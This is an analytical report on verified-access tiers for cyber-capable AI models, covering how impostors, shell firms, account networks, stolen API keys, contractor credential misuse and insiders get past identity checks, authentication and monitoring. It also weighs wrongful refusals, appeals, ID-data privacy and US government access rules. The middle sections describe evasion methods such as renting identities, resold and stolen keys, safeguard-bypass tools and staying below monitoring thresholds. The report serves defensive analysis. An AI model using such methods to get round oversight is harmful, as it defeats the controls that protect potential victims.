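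### False and rented identities

An impostor can forge an identity document, steal one, or pay a real person to apply. A live selfie helps guard against forged and stolen documents, but AI-generated faces are making it less dependable. Confirming the details with the body that issued the document is a stronger check where the law allows it.

When someone rents out their identity, the passport is genuine, the face matches, and the ID check correctly establishes who applied. Authentication fails later, when someone else uses the account, and a hardware key helps little if its owner hands it over. Vetting is more likely to stop this, because a person who rents out a passport is unlikely to have years of public security work to show. Tiers that ask individuals for little evidence of past work rely more on the ID check.

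Renting also weakens the controls that come after admission. If the company closes the account, it bans the lender, and the attacker can look for another. Because OpenAI lets each person verify only one account, the attacker needs a new lender every time. Investigators can still question the lender, who may know who paid. A company could also ask members for a new selfie at unpredictable times, which would force the lender to stay available throughout the attack.

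OpenAI's own check failed without any known attacker. According to its help page, a technical error by OpenAI led it to withdraw access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts, and members who reapplied were not guaranteed approval. OpenAI has not published the dates or the number of accounts.

The process had probably let in some people without a valid check, though there is no public evidence that any of them were dishonest. The fault still matters for risk assessment because estimates of how many impostors a check stops usually assume the check is working. Suppose a check stops 90% of impostors when it works and none when it is broken. If it is broken for one month of the year, the share of impostors admitted that year rises from 10% to 17.5%.

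A company can find such faults sooner by regularly submitting test applications that should be rejected. It also needs a record of how it approved each account. OpenAI could evidently tell which accounts were affected, so it didn't have to check every Blue member again.

### Shell companies and bought companies

A shell company can pass a business identity check because its registration number and address are genuine. The experiment with incorporation agents showed how easily a customer could get such a company without providing ID. To catch one, reviewers have to check what the company has actually done. An impostor would need time and staff to meet Anthropic's rules for small testing firms, which include a year on the register and two certified testers.

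Buying an established firm avoids that delay. The firm's register entry, accreditation and reported vulnerabilities remain genuine, but they describe the work of people who may have left, so a reviewer would be judging the previous owners. If the sale happens after approval, the provider may never examine the new owners. OpenAI's terms oblige customers to report material changes to their answers, but a criminal would not comply. Many countries' company registers list new directors, so a provider could watch the registers and repeat its checks when a firm's directors change.

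No public case involves a fake security firm approved as an AI customer, but criminals have run such a firm before. In 2018 the US Justice Department announced charges against members of FIN7, a hacking group that stole payment card details from American restaurants and other businesses. FIN7 had set up a front company, Combi Security, to look legitimate and recruit hackers. The company claimed to offer penetration testing, and its website listed several of the group's victims as clients.

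A firm like that would have a plausible reason for wanting exploits, and it could advertise for and hire honest testers with real certificates who didn't know whom they were working for. Its weak point would be the client list, because any of the supposed clients could expose the lie. A client reference is therefore much stronger evidence if the reviewer finds the client's contact details independently instead of using those in the application.

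### Networks of many accounts

The largest documented case involved copying a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

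Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through commercial services that resell access. One of these ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. The accounts were spread across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, and new ones replaced those Anthropic banned.

Identity verification failed first, since so many false customers could open accounts. Monitoring each account separately would not have made up for that failure, because the accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which an honest developer using a coding agent might send in a few days. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. MiniMax, which accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges, moved nearly half its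 traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic also traced some of the activity to individuals without checking their passports. Details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. A false identity therefore doesn't always keep an attacker anonymous, at least when the campaign is large enough to leave many clues.

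Anthropic described ordinary access and did not report a breach of a verified cybersecurity tier. However, it said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because fraudsters exploited these routes most often. It didn't explain why, or say whether any of the research programmes loosened Claude's filters. Cheaper access may have been the attraction. A programme that makes entry easier for a deserving group gives impostors a reason to claim they belong to it.

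Large networks would have more trouble with today's tiers. Under OpenAI's one-account rule, 20,000 approved accounts would require 20,000 people willing to show ID, who would probably outnumber the tier's genuine members. Someone who wants help with one attack could divide the work among four or five accounts. Verification therefore hinders industrial-scale copying much more than it hinders a small, skilled team. To catch such a team, providers have to compare requests across accounts and share what they learn with each other, since a group banned by one company can move to another. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

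### Resale and sharing

In November 2026, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. They attributed the attackers' speed and low costs to automated hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted in CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The officials did not say which models the resellers offered, and the reports of their remarks don't mention verified tiers. Their remarks are evidence that people sell access to AI, but not that they sell approved accounts.

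If a member did resell an approved account, identity verification and vetting would have worked, because the seller was genuine. Authentication would have failed once buyers started using the account. Hardware-bound sign-in and approved network addresses stop buyers from signing in with only a password, but a seller can still relay their requests. The provider must then notice that one customer's requests look like the work of many unrelated people. This is difficult with a penetration-testing firm, whose genuine work also covers many clients and kinds of system.

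Whether resale is profitable depends partly on how quickly the provider detects it. Suppose a seller spends $5,000 getting a false business approved and then earns $10,000 a month from buyers. The seller breaks even after about 15 days, so a provider that usually closes such accounts within a week makes resale unprofitable, even if it never identifies any buyers. Without the identity check, the seller could open a replacement account for almost nothing, and fast closure would matter much less.

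Sharing access within an approved organisation is probably more common and less dangerous than sharing it outside, although there are no figures. A tester might let a colleague use an approved laptop because adding the colleague properly takes time. The temptation is strongest in a large team that has reached its seat limit.

### Stolen keys

According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was generating illicit content with customers' API keys for Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people that December.

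Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the network divided the work. Some members built tools to get past the safeguards, others adapted and sold them at different levels of service, and the buyers mostly made sexual images of celebrities. After Microsoft used a court order to seize a website the operation depended on, members began blaming one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer cases to the police.

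Authentication failed in this case. The accounts belonged to genuine customers, but anyone who held a key could act as its owner. These accounts had ordinary access, so the thieves still had to defeat the filters. A key to a trusted-access tier would be worth more to a thief because the provider has already loosened the filters for its owner.

Short-lived credentials are a good defence against this kind of theft. Under Anthropic's seven-day limit, any key that had sat on a public website for more than a week would have been useless. As of November 2026, OpenAI makes Daybreak available only through specific API projects that an organisation has enabled, and never through its default project, so a key leaked from another project gives a thief access only under the standard safeguards. OpenAI also restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved network addresses.

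Legal action is much slower. Microsoft named the defendants seven months after its discovery, while an attacker with an unlocked model might need only hours. Microsoft presented the members' reaction as a sign of deterrence. Their quarrels do suggest that exposure frightened them, but Microsoft gave no figures on whether key theft declined.

### Contractors, resellers and products

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and on documents it had viewed. The source also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

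One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly used that person's credentials and information from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had no indication that the activity spread beyond the vendor.

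*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on 23 April that the group still had access to the model. According to VKTR, Anthropic had not confirmed exactly how the group got in, whether it had cut off the group's access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

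If the reports are accurate, this is the most serious documented case, since outsiders reached a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Authorisation seems to have failed, because credentials issued for a contractor's work apparently gave the group access to a model it had no right to use. Authentication also failed if the contractor's employee let others use those credentials. The outsiders did not deceive the people who admitted organisations to Project Glasswing, and no report mentions a Glasswing member's account.

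Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that access controls are "a policy, not an architecture". A rule against sharing credentials depends on people obeying it, whereas a system can block any device the contractor hasn't registered. A provider could make contractors use the hardware keys, managed devices and approved networks it requires of its most trusted customers. It could also grant permission for each model separately and revoke it when the contract ends.

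The group reportedly avoided offensive tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice it. Software that searches for harmful requests would have found little, even though every request came from someone who shouldn't have had access. A provider therefore also has to watch for signs of unauthorized users, such as an unfamiliar device or more users than the contractor has employees. It isn't public whether Anthropic had noticed the group before Bloomberg reported on it.

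Resellers and products built on a model create a similar gap, since the provider checks the intermediary and may know nothing about its customers. Separate approval for client services also covers only the intermediary, so products with fixed outputs protect better against a dishonest customer.

### Attackers who don't need a tier

Many attackers don't need the capabilities that tiers restrict. The NCSC observed that none of the weaknesses in the recent attacks were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that attackers were using older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an agent given rudimentary instructions found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

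The small number of known tier breaches is weak evidence that the checks work, since most attackers may never have tried them. Those who do try probably want to find unknown flaws or attack well-defended targets. They will tend to have more skill and money than the average attacker, so a provider that tests its checks against amateurs will overestimate how well the checks work.

Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were approaching the cyber abilities of the leading companies' models, and that underground markets were selling jailbroken models. These alternatives reduce the incentive to cheat but may not eliminate it, because the companies have kept adding stronger restricted models.

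### The approved insider

An insider who will misuse the model has a genuine identity, a real job and a legitimate need for it, so the company admits them even when identity verification, vetting and authentication all work as intended. The remaining defences are authorisation and monitoring.

A person may spend years working toward a trusted position. From 2021, a developer using the name Jia Tan gradually became a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and in February 2024 hid a back door in it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it the next month after noticing that logins on a test machine were slightly slow. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. An ID check might have exposed or deterred this person, but reviewers for an access tier could take the public record of useful work, which was largely real, as a sign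 of good faith.

An approved organisation can also hire an impostor. In July 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers use Americans' identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies. Anthropic may have seen ID from only one member of a 75-person red team, so the employer has to catch such a hire.

The risk of a leak or misuse also grows with the total number of people who have access, even if each team is small. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the participating companies had probably been able to use Mythos, which made a leak nearly inevitable. If 5,000 people had access and each independently had a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaking or misusing it in a year, the chance of at least one incident would be about 63%. A Specialized Access team of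 25 would have only a 0.5% chance, but 200 such teams would together have the same 63% chance.

Monitoring can find dishonest insiders, but it will also flag many honest people. Suppose five of the 5,000 members are dishonest, and in a given month the software flags 80% of the dishonest members and 2% of the honest ones. It would flag four dishonest members and about 100 honest ones. Honest penetration testers routinely ask for help with attacks, so the real false-alarm rate could be higher.

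The employer can sort these alerts better than the AI company can, because it can check whether someone had scheduled the test. Sending alerts to the customer, as Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards does, therefore suits this threat well, provided they go to someone outside the employee's team. Otherwise, a corrupt team leader could dismiss them.

Some crimes are also easier to detect through monitoring than others. An insider who attacks a stranger's live system has to direct the model or its tools at that system, so software can compare the target with the employer's list of approved tests. Limits on outbound network traffic can also block the attack. But an insider who looks for unknown flaws in popular software can do all the work on a local copy. The requests look the same whether the person plans to report the flaw or sell it, and any sale happens where neither the provider nor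 the employer is watching.

An employer could make such a sale riskier by having the system copy every flaw the model finds into a register that testers can't edit, and checking that someone has reported each one to the software's maker. The insider could still sell a flaw before the maker fixed it, but quick reporting would give a buyer less time to use it. If attackers exploited the flaw, the register would show who had known about it first.

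## Who is wrongly kept out, and who decides?

Access checks probably refuse more honest people than attackers, because honest applicants greatly outnumber attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic make nearly all of these decisions themselves. The US government helps review applicants for Anthropic's highest cybersecurity tier, and in June 2026 it decided which customers could use a new OpenAI model.

### What the arithmetic means for appeals

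The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a trusted-access tier and 20 of them are attackers. The check catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly refuses 5% of everyone else.

| | Admitted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants | 9,481 | 499 | 9,980 |
| Attackers | 2 | 18 | 20 |

The check works, cutting attackers from one in 500 applicants to about one in 4,700 members. But more than 96% of the people it refuses are honest, so a refusal is weak evidence that someone is dangerous. If the company closed the ordinary accounts of everyone it refused, or passed their names to other AI companies as suspects, it would act against about 28 honest people for every attacker.

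A second review would correct many of these mistakes but would also let in some attackers. Suppose a different reviewer looks at all 517 refusals and admits 80% of the honest people and 10% of the attackers. The company could instead make the first check stricter, so that it catches 95% of attackers but refuses 10% of honest applicants.

| Design | Honest people refused | Attackers admitted |
|---|---|---|
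| One check | 499 | 2 |
| One check and a second review of every refusal | 100 | About 4 |
| One stricter check | 998 | 1 |

The second review lets in 399 more honest people and about two more attackers. The stricter check refuses 499 more honest people to stop one attacker. Which is better depends on how much harm an attacker could do with access. The second review looks worthwhile for a tier that mainly lightens the filters on a public model, but if the tier unlocks attacks on power grids, two more attackers could easily do harm that outweighs what 399 researchers would gain.

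The tradeoff gets worse if honest people give up sooner than attackers do. If only a third of the honest people appealed but every attacker did, the second review would admit 133 honest people and the same two attackers. Long forms and slow replies make this more likely, because a hobbyist will abandon an appeal more readily than someone who expects to make money from the access.

Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days and advises them to check that they used the right account and chose the right kind of verification, business or individual. This works well for clerical mistakes, which applicants can't fix by editing or cancelling a submitted application. It works less well for applicants with thin evidence, who will probably fail each time for the same reason. But an attacker who changed the story each time, with an independent 10% chance per attempt, would have a 41%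 chance of getting in within five attempts.

### Honest people who look wrong on paper

In practice, access checks make more mistakes about some applicants than others. A bank's security team can show audit reports and a company registration, while a student who has found a few software flaws has little to show. Some experienced people have the same problem. A tester whose contracts forbid publication has no public reports, and a researcher in a country that prosecutes people for probing software may publish only under a pseudonym. An impostor with an invented career would also have a short public record, so a reviewer who rejects everyone with a short record will stop some attackers but also most of these honest people.

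Rules exclude other people no matter how good their evidence is. A freelance penetration tester who applies to Anthropic as an individual can't get the tier designed for penetration testing, and OpenAI can't approve applicants outside its supported regions, whatever their credentials. A hospital in an unsupported country faces the same criminals as hospitals elsewhere, and it may have less money to hire people who can do security work without AI.

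An employee can also be excluded from both of OpenAI's routes. Individual access requires Advanced Account Security, which OpenAI doesn't offer on accounts that an employer manages through an enterprise plan. If the employer hasn't applied for Daybreak, the employee has to persuade it to apply or pay for a personal account, which the employer may not allow for work. Owners of two TrustKey security keys, the T110 and T120, have to buy another key because those models don't qualify.

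People who are refused can still use the public models, but Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work. Refusals also harm people who never applied. If a volunteer maintainer can't confirm that a reported flaw is real, everyone who uses the software may wait longer for the fix. A security consultant who can't get Claude or GPT to help may do the same honest work on a downloadable model with no filters or monitoring, where the provider can't see it.

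### Bans and the missing explanation

Losing access can hurt a firm more than never having it, because the firm may have promised clients work that depends on the model. Providers are likely to revoke access by mistake, since approved penetration tests look much like attacks.

In the clearest public case, some Daybreak Blue members lost access because of a technical fault at OpenAI. OpenAI had good reason to repeat the checks, because it could no longer be sure who had passed. But its error harmed honest members, and it could have reduced that harm by reviewing them before new applicants.

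Under OpenAI's procedures, a member can ask support staff to look at a clearly defensive request that the filters blocked, but staff don't tell an applicant why verification failed. Even if the system offers another attempt, the applicant doesn't know whether to send a sharper photograph, use a different document or give up.

Companies have a reason not to tell rejected applicants exactly why they failed, since a precise explanation would help an impostor do better next time. A broad category would help much less. If the company says that a document was unreadable, that two names didn't match or that it wanted more evidence of security work, an honest applicant knows what to fix and an attacker learns little that the application form didn't already reveal. American lenders also face fraud, and they have to give people they turn down the specific reasons, at least on request.

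European data-protection law also gives people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. A professional who can't work without access might argue that a refusal qualifies. A hobbyist would have a weaker case. The companies could avoid the question by having a person review every disputed refusal. Reviewing 517 refusals at half an hour each would take one person about seven weeks.

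### Passports and faces

To get access, applicants hand over information that is hard to replace if stolen. Unlike a password, which takes a minute to change, a passport takes weeks to replace, and a face cannot be replaced. Daybreak applicants also have to trust the security of Persona, the supplier that checks their documents.

Companies that verify identities have had serious security lapses. In June 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that AU10TIX, which checked identities for companies including TikTok and Uber, had left an administrator's login details exposed online for more than a year. They could have given hackers access to images of identity documents. AU10TIX said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the data.

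In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that hackers who had broken into a customer-support supplier might have seen the ID photos of about 70,000 users. The users had sent the photos to appeal decisions about their age. A fair appeals process can therefore create a new privacy risk if staff ask for more documents and keep them in an ordinary support system.

A leak from a cybersecurity tier would be worse than most, because it could reveal who has access as well as their identity documents. Criminals who want an unlocked model could use the list to choose whose laptop to break into. A foreign intelligence service might be interested in the names on a government red team. The leak could also endanger researchers who work under pseudonyms, even if nobody misused their passports.

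Deleting the documents after the check would reduce these risks, but a company needs some record of the people it has banned to keep them out. It could store only a code computed from the passport number and a secret key, and compare it with the code for each new application. There are few enough possible passport numbers that, without the key, a thief could compute the code for all of them and find the match. The method fails when a banned person renews the passport or uses a driving licence instead. A stored face scan would catch more of those people, but it is the most sensitive record to lose. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to destroy face scans once they have served their purpose, and no later than three years after the person's last contact with the company.

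### What the US government did in 2026

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that let the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. Participation was voluntary, and the order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Export controls proved much stronger, since the 12 June ban on foreign nationals led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline until the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that this followed a review of national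 security concerns.

The more permissive model therefore came back first. This makes sense if officials worried mainly about who used a model, since they could examine a small group but not the whole public. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who had read an analysis of the Amazon research on Fable's filters, doubted that the action had any factual basis. He told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the case for it, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

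Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers that the administration had approved, and didn't name them. It agreed to this as a temporary step but said that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default".

Three weeks later, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration was choosing which companies could use the latest models. A White House official told CNBC that it doesn't provide approvals for private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, because a government can influence who gets access without formally approving a release. After the shutdown of Fable 5, an AI company would have reason to treat an official's request as more than a suggestion.

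Officials finished the framework for the voluntary reviews by its 1 August deadline. The framework tests how well models can hack, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the White House went through the framework with selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it, so outsiders couldn't learn which models it covered or what thresholds it used.

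The framework also involves "trusted partners", organisations that get the most advanced models before the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but companies that wanted to join couldn't find out how the programme worked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it was also unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

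The table gives the latest known position of each measure.

| Measure in 2026 | Effect on access | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June | Voluntary government review before release | Framework finished in August and still unpublished on 10 September |
| Export controls of 12 June | Took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from everyone | Lifted on 30 June |
| Approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | About 20 customers | Over by August, when OpenAI was offering the model generally |
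| "Trusted partner" list | Early use of the most advanced models | Members and criteria not public when the framework was finished in August |
| Joint review of Specialized Access, October | The government helps Anthropic judge applicants | In force in early December |
| Accord of 29 September | Controls inside AI companies, checked by outside auditors | Non-binding, with a deadline of 31 December for hiring auditors |

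*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) describes the position on 10 September. Later that month, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of its goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

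The promises reported from the accord don't cover which customers a company admits. The auditors could still help people who have been turned away by reviewing each company's unpublished refusal rate and the share of appeals that succeed, without revealing how the company's checks work.

### Four answers to who should decide

In April, OpenAI said it aimed for broad access based on objective criteria. The best argument for this is that rules limit the company's discretion. If a small hospital and a large bank can pass the same test, OpenAI doesn't have to decide which of them matters more, and applicants can prepare for the test. Broad access also reaches the many small organisations that attackers find easiest to break into.

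Documents reveal little about intentions, and OpenAI hasn't relied on objective criteria alone, as its short customer list for GPT-6 Cyber showed. The argument for broad access holds up well for Daybreak Blue, where an impostor gains least, but is much weaker for a model that writes new attacks on request.

Anthropic favours widening access in stages, so that the defenders of the most important software get a head start on attackers. In August it argued that the quickest way to reach the teams protecting hospitals and utilities was to put Mythos inside the security products they already use. This approach also partly addresses the complaint about false refusals, because someone with no public record can still buy the product.

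Under staged access, the company chooses who goes first, and everyone else has to wait while that group fixes its systems. A bug hunter can't test a new idea through a product that only returns patches. Later groups also get access only if the company keeps widening it. Anthropic has done so so far, but no outside body could have forced it to.

Government approval has three advantages. Officials may know from intelligence that a company that looks ordinary works for a hostile state. They can apply one decision to every AI provider, so that a customer refused by Anthropic can't go to OpenAI instead. They also answer to voters, at least in principle. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for alarming officials about Mythos but agreed that there was "some truth" in its warning.

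Those advantages depend on a process that people can see and challenge. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that appointees were choosing companies one at a time, with "No law. No process. No oversight." An applicant refused by a company at least knows whom to ask, while a company left off the government's list might not know that officials had considered it. Officials may also favour domestic firms or political allies, and researchers abroad have no vote. A government role seems reasonable for the few teams that attack power grids with permission, if officials publish the criteria and explain their decisions. The case for officials choosing the first 20 customers of a general-purpose model is much weaker.

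Other critics object to anyone deciding who gets access. A company that gets a powerful model months before its rivals do can use it for much more than security, so an access list can determine who wins in ordinary business. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell security tools, and some applicants to their access tiers are competitors.

Stan (2026) made a similar argument about the government's rules in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the August briefings, so the largest laboratories could plan around requirements that their competitors hadn't seen. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition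 Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), called for the government to develop the rules transparently. Officials have a fair reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the criteria for trusted partners.

Many of these critics would rather have open models, which anyone can download and run. Users don't have to show a passport, nobody keeps a record of a client's weaknesses, and no company can ban a researcher by mistake. A student in an unsupported region gets the same tool as a bank. In the invented example, all 499 honest people would get access, but so would all 20 attackers and any other attackers who would never have applied. The developer also couldn't take the model back after discovering what it could do.

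### When anyone can download a similar model

Restricting access to a model is most useful when the model is far better than anything a refused person could use instead. British officials already attribute some of this autumn's attacks to cheap open models. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, it warned that "Cheap, fast AI models with powerful cyber capabilities are around the corner", as quoted by IDM, a trade publication.

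The gate prevents less harm as open models improve. In the earlier example, suppose that each of the 18 refused attackers would have caused five units of harm with the restricted model and can cause one unit with the best open model. The gate then prevents 72 units. If open models improve enough for each attacker to cause four units, the gate prevents 18. If they catch up completely, it prevents none, but the company still turns away 499 honest people and stores thousands of passports.

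Honest people who are refused access also lose less as open models improve, because they can use those models instead. But they may be less free to switch than attackers are. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and some employers won't allow them. In 2025 the US government considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. It also considered trade restrictions that would have cut off American access without a licence, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A law-abiding defender would obey such rules, but a criminal could download the same model from a server abroad. The rules would make a wrongful refusal more harmful and do little to stop the attacker.

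The government's review of new models doesn't close the gap. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the plan would exempt lower-cost open models. The exemption would spare small developers a process they could hardly afford, but a cheap open model with strong hacking skills could then be released without any test, while officials examine a hosted model whose developer can monitor users and close accounts.

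Gates still have some value for as long as the leading companies stay ahead, because each new model restores their lead over downloadable ones. But a gate only delays access to a capability, so companies should remove it once downloadable models catch up. Every few months, a company could train the refusals out of the best downloadable model, as an attacker would, and run it through the same exploit-writing tests as its restricted model. Once the scores were close, it could open that tier to anyone with a verified account and keep the strict checks for its newest model. Test scores would be an imperfect guide, since a large downloadable model needs expensive hardware and some skill to run, but the company would at least have to justify keeping an old restriction.

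The head start is also useful only if defenders spend it fixing flaws, and maintainers have so far patched only a small share of those Anthropic has reported to them. A patch protects nobody until people install it, so a hospital that takes a year to update its systems gains little from a six-month head start.
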